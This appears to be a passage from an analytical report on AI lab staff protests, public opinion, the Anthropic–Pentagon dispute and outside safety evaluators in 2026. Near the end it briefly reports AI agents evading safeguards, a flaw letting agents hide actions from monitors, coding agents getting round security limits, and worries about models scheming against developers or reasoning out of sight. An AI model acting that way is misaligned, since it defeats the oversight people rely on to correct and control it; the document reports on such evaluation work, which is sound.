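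The board made things worse by refusing to explain itself. In the letter, employees said the board was incapable of overseeing OpenAI and claimed its members had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Staff were furious, although this was close to what they had agreed to on paper, since every employee had signed a document putting the Charter ahead of their own financial stake. Their psychological contract differed from the written one. They believed they had been promised a successful company that was also safe, and few seem to have expected the board ever to choose between the two.

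Distrust of the board best explains why people who cared about safety also signed. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, said he regretted it and added his name. Jan Leike publicly called on the board to resign. His resignation six months later suggests that he didn't generally sympathise with Altman's priorities, but that weekend he trusted the directors even less than he trusted Altman.

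Money probably explains the number of signatures better than loyalty or distrust does, because it gave nearly everyone the same reason to sign. Employees also had a strong incentive to follow the crowd. Once 500 colleagues had threatened to leave, anyone who stayed risked being left at a company with few staff, whatever they thought of its chief executive. The last 200 signatures are therefore much weaker evidence of opinion than the first 500. Hardly anyone refused to sign, so we can't check whether people with fewer shares were less likely to do so.

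### How concerned staff can disappear from a stable company

A lab can lose most of its safety-minded employees without an unusual rise in turnover. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's make-up caused by who joins and who leaves.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom are strongly concerned about safety. Each year 30 per cent of the concerned staff leave, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The lab replaces everyone who leaves, but only one in ten new hires is strongly concerned. In the first year it loses 60 concerned employees and 80 others, and hires 14 concerned people and 126 others, which leaves it with 154 concerned employees. The pattern repeats the next year with slightly different numbers.

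| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concerned staff | 200 | 154 | about 121 |
| Other staff | 800 | 846 | about 879 |
| Departures during the year | | 140 (14%) | about 131 (13%) |
| Concerned share of staff | 20% | 15.4% | about 12% |

Turnover fell from 14 to 13 per cent because fewer concerned people were left to resign. Neither figure would worry many managers, and they might be pleased by the fall. If the pattern continued for many years, turnover would settle at just under 11 per cent and the share of staff who were concerned at less than 4 per cent. Staff surveys might show better morale each year because the unhappiest people would have left.

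The lab could prevent this by keeping concerned staff or hiring more of them. To stay at 200 strongly concerned staff in the first year, it would need 60 of its 140 replacements to be strongly concerned, or 43 per cent instead of 10. This would be difficult for a company with a poor reputation for safety, because the people it needs are most likely to have heard about that reputation.

Fast growth can have a similar effect even when nobody leaves. Suppose the same lab keeps all 1,000 employees and hires 4,000 more, again with one in ten strongly concerned. It would then have 600 concerned people among 5,000, which is also 12 per cent. Anthropic has grown by about this much since the end of 2024, though nobody outside the company knows how concerned its recruits are. The growing lab would have three times as many concerned people to do safety research, but they would be just as heavily outnumbered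 in a staff vote or an argument over a launch date.

The numbers in the example are invented, and the effect could run the other way. If Meta's money mainly attracts people who don't worry much about safety, the staff who stay at the labs they leave will be more concerned on average. Many of the safety researchers who left OpenAI also went to Anthropic, so the industry as a whole lost fewer of them than OpenAI did. To measure the effect, a lab would have to report departures and new hires separately for its safety teams, and ask staff anonymously how much they worry about safety when they join and when they leave.

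## How the public, customers, lawmakers and rivals respond

### Polls on slowing AI down

Most Americans want companies to develop AI more slowly, and did so before most of the resignations and broken promises that upset lab employees. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Eighty-two per cent did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

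Later polls found similar majorities, though their size depends partly on the question. The Axios Harris 100 poll of May 2025 asked whether companies should get AI right even if progress was slower, or move fast and risk mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reported that 77 per cent chose the slower option, but the mention of mistakes probably made the faster one less appealing. In December 2025 pollsters for Fox News gave 1,001 registered voters a harder choice, between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten still preferred careful development.

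Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked American adults a more neutral question, whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said too fast, 8 per cent too slowly and 27 per cent about right. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) adds that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said too fast.

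Few people want to stop AI altogether. In a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted AI development to slow down (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The United States can do both only if China slows down too or the United States has a comfortable lead.

Trust in the companies is very low. Tavern Research asked 2,257 likely voters in late 2025 whether they trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", and only 18 per cent of Republicans, 9 per cent of independents and 8 per cent of Democrats said they did, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Demand Progress, which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned the poll, but people in the CBS survey also doubted that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own. People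 don't have much faith in the alternatives either. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, slightly more than chose Congress or the states.

None of these polls measured how people react when a particular leader says or does something. The two from September 2026 took place shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but people had many other reasons to worry. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. The pollsters could have isolated the effect of a statement, such as Elon Musk's remark that safety is everyone's job, by showing it to a random half of their sample and comparing that half's trust in xAI with the other half's. Such an experiment might find only a small effect, because trust that starts at 8 per cent can't fall much further.

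Voters can punish politicians more easily than companies, but they had no obvious way to do so over AI. In the September poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI. But only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In late February 2026, customers had a more specific event to react to, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the American government's classified networks. The Pentagon now wanted to use them without restrictions. Amodei refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience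 accede" to the demand.

The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. In the same statement, Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. The Pentagon said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove people from decisions about targets. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides might be defining "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently.

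The hardest disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over data that anyone can buy, such as records of people's locations and web browsing. According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Anthropic would let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on such commercial data. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, said losing access to public information would hurt military readiness.

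On Friday 27 February Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allowed the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes". The contract barred the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons only in cases where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.

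OpenAI argued that its practical safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's had been. Its models would run only in the cloud, which it thought would prevent their use in fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the weapon itself. It would also keep control of its filters and involve staff with security clearances. Transformer questioned this argument because military intelligence agencies already bought Americans' data and considered this legal. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, conceded that the company could not stop an agency from buying such data.

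Altman admitted the following Monday that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reported. He said he had been trying to calm the dispute. OpenAI had in fact told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the supply chain label and asked it to offer every lab the same terms. The same day, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data, and said that agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. This addressed Transformer's main complaint on paper, but The Intercept (2026) objected that the public still had no proof that OpenAI's red lines would hold.

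Altman also had to convince his staff. He explained the amendment in an internal memo, which he then published on X, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. He also called an all-staff meeting for the Tuesday. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed the open letter on military AI. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, publicly defended the deal, while Sarah Shoker, the former head of its geopolitics team, said its wording did not completely ban surveillance. There is no count of how many employees agreed with either of them.

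### What users did, and for how long

Users reacted immediately. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as the day before, and that one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States.

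These percentages exaggerate the revolt, partly because Sensor Tower did not say how many people removed the app. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13 per cent that Saturday, but by Sunday they were about 2 per cent below the previous week's level. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* reports that Sensor Tower found a fall in ChatGPT's American downloads on the Sunday, while another research firm, Similarweb, estimated a slight rise.

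ChatGPT was back at the top of the App Store by 9 March, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs OpenAI App Store War* (2026). But many of Claude's new users stayed. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly briefing from an app-tracking firm, gives each chatbot's share of daily use among the leading apps in the United States.

| 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
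| January | 1.5% | 45.3% | about 25% |
| February | about 4% | 42% | about 25% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% | about 25% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% | about 25% |

ChatGPT was losing share well before the dispute. Its share fell from 57 per cent in August 2025 to 42 per cent in February, or about 2.5 percentage points a month, and then by about 2 points a month, so the boycott does not seem to have sped up the decline. Claude clearly gained, but the dispute may not be the only reason. In its March briefing, Apptopia mainly credited a better product and Anthropic's app-install campaigns. That explanation looks less complete after Apptopia reported in April that Claude's daily users had risen by 167 per cent in one month. Weeks of news coverage must also have introduced Claude to people who had no opinion about the Pentagon.

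It is even harder to say how much of this was about safety. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was partly about safety, because he said current models were too unreliable to control them, but the surveillance dispute was about civil liberties. Politics was involved from the start, since Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The boycott campaign QuitGPT had begun in January, before the Pentagon deal, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* Barrientos, in *Anthropic’s Claude Hits #1 as ChatGPT Boycott Claims First Major Tech Scalp*, traced it to anger about political donations. QuitGPT claims 2.5 million signatures, but that figure doesn't show how many people cancelled their subscriptions.

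Digiday pointed out that in the same week, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. This should have counted against Anthropic if users were comparing the two companies' safety policies, but most had probably never heard of the pledge, and a fight with the Pentagon was easier to understand. A company can therefore gain a reputation for caution from one public refusal while weakening a rule that matters more to its own researchers.

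### Congress after Coxon's resignation

After Coxon resigned in September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, a Reuters story published by CNA, described a broader response than earlier staff warnings had received, including from politicians who seldom discuss AI.

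Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, read Coxon's whole thread and called it "highly concerning", according to *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* in International Business Times. Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote separately to OpenAI asking for details of its agents' attacks and attempts to evade safeguards. Sam Liccardo and other House Democrats asked the speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the coming recess until Congress acted, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*.

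Many of the proposals predated Coxon's post. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, already had a bill with a Republican co-sponsor to require a "kill switch" that lets people turn off any AI system, and he called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing it. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar were already working on a ban on superintelligence. Six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models in July, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (The Korea Times, 2026). Cruz said he was working on a bill with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, who had told reporters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Coxon's post brought these lawmakers more attention, but there is little sign that it changed what they wanted.

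The House had only four more working days before the November election, and Johnson did not use them for a general AI bill. He said an emergency session would lose the race to China and that "we don't need everybody to panic right now". An anonymous senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility. The same lawmaker supported a new AI committee, mainly because its staff could "do that work for me".

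Trump went much further than Johnson. On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*. When he telephoned a conference that day, he repeated the accusation but said that "we have to be a little bit careful" and act prudently without stopping an industry, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*.

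### Barak's criticism of Grok 4

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it did not publish a system card, a document describing a model's safety tests and their results. Barak, a Harvard professor on leave at OpenAI, publicly called the release irresponsible because of this omission, according to The Vanguard USA. Samuel Marks of Anthropic also criticized xAI, saying that the other leading labs, including his own, had problems with their release practices but at least tested their models and documented the findings. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results, however, so other researchers could not judge the quality of the tests.

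OpenAI also had not published most of its safety work, according to Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left the company. He wrote that many people there worked on safety problems such as biological weapons and self-harm. The Vanguard USA reported his account alongside Barak's complaint.

Barak and Marks both worked for companies that would benefit if customers distrusted xAI. That is a good reason to be cautious about, for example, their opinions of Musk's motives or their choice of which company to criticise. But anyone could check whether xAI had published a system card, so the critics' jobs are a poor reason to ignore a claim about that. A rival's researcher also takes some risk in making such a complaint, because journalists may then ask about the researcher's own employer.

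Readers had more reason for caution seven months later, when Barak defended OpenAI's Pentagon deal. He said that the agreement did not allow the Pentagon to analyse bulk data on Americans, but when pressed he could not point to a clause that prevented it. OpenAI later added such a clause. He may have been right about what the two sides intended, but readers had to take his word for it, which they had not needed to do over Grok 4.

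### Investors

There is no clear evidence that a safety dispute has cost OpenAI or Anthropic funding. Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract in February and dropped its pledge to pause. About three months later, it raised $65 billion at a reported valuation of $965 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that both companies filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June, within days of publishing warnings about the technology. Investors may have thought the risks were small, already allowed for them in the price, or cared much more about growth.

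Neither company's shares traded publicly during the disputes of 2024 or for most of 2026, so there was no daily share price to show how investors reacted to resignations. Private funding rounds are too rare, and reflect too many other things, to show this instead. Pointer reported that OpenAI postponed its listing in the autumn after cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but did not say that one decision had caused the other.

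Share prices reacted most clearly to caution. Stocks slipped on the morning of 14 September, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had all supported slower development. The Associated Press linked the fall to the prospect of less demand for chips and data centres. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the companies that would lose that business are mostly suppliers, but the fall suggests why an executive might find it easier to promise speed. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described both labs as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that they were being careful.

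### The case against the warnings

Some critics dismiss the warnings as marketing. The Next Web suggested that policy papers might serve as "reputational insurance", which would let a lab say, if something went wrong, that it had warned everyone. After Coxon's resignation, Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, complained of "hyperbolic scare tactics" that he thought hid a political agenda.

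Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that years of hype from companies such as Anthropic persuaded the military to rely on models that make too many mistakes for a job in which people die. "He caused this mess," she said of Amodei during the Pentagon dispute. She doubts the labs' most dramatic warnings, but she wants the government to ban generative AI from controlling weapons. She fears that a chatbot will misidentify a target, not that it will turn against humanity. Talk of extinction could easily distract people from this more ordinary danger.

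Others suspect the labs of wanting regulation that would suit them. Vice-President JD Vance said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" when so many AI companies begged the government to regulate them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told the companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves and doubted that their motives were purely altruistic, according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can often afford rules that would ruin a small competitor. But it is hard to reconcile with Trump's own objection. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and rules that bankrupted the labs could not also make them money.

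Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wants stricter rules, said technology companies had long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He gave the example of OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. In 2023 Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute noticed that when OpenAI called for regulation, it usually meant rules for AGI or for models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. If Bores and West are right, the labs care more about appearing to want burdensome rules than about getting them. That would be a good reason to distrust the executives, but researchers such as Coxon, who gave up his shares in Anthropic, could still be right about the danger.

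Competition with China is another argument against a pause. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on the day Coxon resigned that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Sacks thought China very unlikely to join any global agreement. Chinese companies have competitive models, so the United States might well lose its lead during a long pause. Altman replied in effect that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies justified recklessness, and he asked for the government's help with international coordination. Winning the race is worth much less if the winner can't control the system, and Bessent and Coxon disagree about whether that is likely.

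The argument about China also applies much better to a pause of several years than to the smaller precautions lab employees and rival researchers have asked for. Setting up live monitoring before a cybersecurity test might delay a release by a few weeks. xAI could have published the results of its safety tests on Grok 4 with hardly any delay.

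## Whether the reaction changes what companies do

AI companies have changed course several times after their staff protested. It is harder to show that the protests caused the changes, because the protests usually came at about the same time as an accident, a lawsuit or a planned share sale.

### The bargaining argument

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used an idea from labour economics to explain why AI staff might be able to restrain their employers. Each side's bargaining power depends on how much it can make the other side lose by refusing a deal, and on how well it can bear its own losses. A company whose AI researchers stop work can't easily replace them or operate with only a few staff, while the researchers can find well-paid jobs elsewhere. Belfield's paper opens with a similar point from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who in 2019 advised researchers to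 "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

Belfield reviewed campaigns from 2013 to 2019. In one, 50 researchers boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre it ran with an arms company, and KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons. In another, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, which helped end the company's practice of forcing full-time staff to settle disputes outside court. Belfield chose these cases as illustrations and interviewed activists, so his selection may make protest look more effective than it usually is. He did mention that campaigns against contracts with American immigration agencies were less clearly successful.

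Applied to a frontier lab in 2026, the argument needs five premises:

- The staff have scarce skills.
- Enough of them share the concern.
- They can act together.
- Executives believe that they would really leave or stop work.
- The company's rivals don't simply gain from its restraint.

The first premise is still true for some people. Belfield expected universities to train many more AI specialists, which would weaken each one's bargaining power unless demand grew as fast. Meta's offers in 2025 suggest that demand for the best researchers grew faster than supply. But Anthropic has grown very quickly, so it has evidently found most of the people it needs.

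AI that does research could weaken this premise much more than new graduates do. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", Axios reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If 100 researchers do equal shares of a lab's work and ten of them resign, the lab loses a tenth of its output. If models do half the work, the lab loses a twentieth, and the models may be able to make up part of that loss. The lab would then be closer to running on the skeleton crew that Belfield thought impossible.

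The people who direct the models might become harder to replace, but there would be fewer of them, and they would probably be senior staff close to management. Staff who want to use their bargaining power therefore have a reason to do it soon.

Which jobs the concerned staff do matters more than how many of them there are. About a tenth of frontier lab staff signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July, by one signatory's estimate, and some of them run the research at their companies. A tenth of the staff could delay a model if they included most of the team training it, but not if they were scattered across sales, law and customer support. Belfield cited a British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. The survey is old and small, but it suggests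 that AI staff are more willing than technology workers in general to leave for this reason.

Belfield thought staff's ability to act together was a weak point, because few technology workers belong to unions and many have signed non-disclosure agreements. He also doubted whether a larger AI community, whose members had not all been to the same small conferences, would stay as united. In 2026 staff used encrypted chats and open letters to find one another across companies, but the signatories of the July letter disagreed about how urgent a slowdown was. Nearly all of a lab's employees have threatened to leave only once, and they did so to have their chief executive reinstated.

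Outsiders rarely learn whether executives believe a threat to resign. When OpenAI paused some of its work on new models in August 2026, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, said that more OpenAI researchers would leave without a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed several people who had recently left the company, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, and Joshua Achiam. Freedman's explanation is plausible, but he is an outsider, and Axios did not say why these people had left.

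The premise about rivals is probably the hardest to satisfy, because if one lab's staff force it to slow down, a less careful competitor may take the lead. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that staff can also push rivals toward responsible practices. He writes that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice.

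This would be an easy and effective form of pressure, though Amodei is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's influence. Mowshowitz liked the idea but warned in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice whether or not it affected their decision, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits want. He also pointed out that by competing with other companies, Anthropic encourages them to build powerful AI faster, even if it also encourages them to be more careful.

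### Google and Project Maven

The best-known victory for protesting AI staff is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. The company said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. By April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

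At the start of June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Executives rarely give direct evidence that a protest affected a decision, but Greene said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Gizmodo, which had first reported Google's involvement.

Google published AI principles a few days later. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The staff had asked for a promise covering all warfare technology, so they got only part of what they wanted. In October, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth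 up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles.

The signatories were only about 4 per cent of the staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They succeeded partly because Google would lose little money by giving up the contract. Google reportedly told employees that it was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed that some managers hoped for far more. Belfield also noted that Google depends on public goodwill because ordinary people use its products, whereas Palantir, a software company, relies on a few large clients and so has less to fear from public opinion.

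Google's staff had changed what their employer did, but Palantir later took over much of the work on Maven, and the Pentagon still got its software. The staff also had to fight each project separately. Later in 2018, two employees campaigning against Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" (quoted in Belfield).

Google returned to military work while its weapons pledge was still in force. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In April 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. By then Google had a strong commercial reason to seek government contracts and was much less tolerant of protest.

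On 4 February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge, the clearest promise researchers had won, along with a promise not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. Hassabis, who had told researchers in 2019 how much power they had over companies, explained the decision in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior vice-president. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. In its new principles Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but did not rule out any category of product.

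Parul Koul, a Google engineer who leads the Alphabet Workers Union, told Wired it was deeply concerning that Google had dropped the pledge without consulting its employees or the public. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021, told Bloomberg that the company was erasing the work of many people in ethical AI. In April the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, partly because of the decision, but Google did not restore the pledge.

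Staff protest restrained Google in 2018, and the pledge lasted more than six and a half years. But Google had made the promise to itself, so it could withdraw it whenever the business argument changed. A company can also wait out a protest, because the staff who organised it gradually leave and are replaced by people who took no part.

### The promises of September 2026

The week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He also said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards, according to The Irish Times. Amodei published his essay that Saturday, 12 September.

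Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from the weaker models of the time about controlling later ones. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

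Amodei was careful to say that pacing did not mean stopping. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Some of this would need government help, because of legal obstacles.
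- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The evaluators also matter to the other two steps, because a lab is unlikely to slow down for long if it can't check that its competitors are slowing down too.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that his reply included no policy. Hassabis also expressed support.

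### Anthropic lets METR in

The labs still had to decide what "employee-level access" meant. In mid-October Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A technical detail that is valuable to a competitor may also be essential to judging whether a model is dangerous. On 14 October METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any limits on access.

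Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

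Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. This makes the arrangement sound a little more independent than it is, because banks can't choose their examiners or send them away. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern.

METR is also the only organisation with this much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, which includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval.

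METR's staff can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture (basic design) of Anthropic's models. Not seeing the architecture could matter a great deal, because new designs could let models reason without writing their thoughts down. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been arguing against such designs. An evaluator who can't examine the architecture may notice that a model writes down less of its reasoning, but will find it harder to establish why.

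### OpenAI's pilot and its four assessors

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described a trial they had run at OpenAI over the summer. Each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building.

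The external evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, though they had not checked this. Two people found these serious weaknesses in three weeks, which is a good argument for giving more external evaluators access.

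OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Hindustan Times, but the agreement did not let the evaluators disclose the redactions independently. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed an embarrassing conclusion or instructions that would help an attacker. METR and Redwood expected more openness in future.

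On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* set out what each would do:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six there for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed.
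- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Some of the publishing terms were better than those of the summer trial. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings OpenAI dislikes, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

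Mowshowitz thought all four were credible choices and was glad OpenAI had hired them, but he said their access was "nothing like employee level". The engagements are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits who they can talk to. None of the four is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the job Amodei listed first when he described what evaluators are for.

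Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why these negotiations were needed when Altman had already publicly promised access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in dispute with the company, but the published terms support his complaint.

By December 2026, Anthropic had delivered most of what it promised on evaluators, with an important exception for architecture. OpenAI had given outsiders valuable access but had not kept Altman's promise. It plans longer engagements, including about eight more weeks with Transluce in early 2027, which could still fulfill the promise.

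The rest of Amodei's plan had hardly begun. In his November essay he was still outlining the laws he wanted, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. The US government had agreed to set up an incident hotline with China, which he welcomed. But Trump had rejected a slowdown, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quoted the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development of AI.

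### Steps that came before the protests

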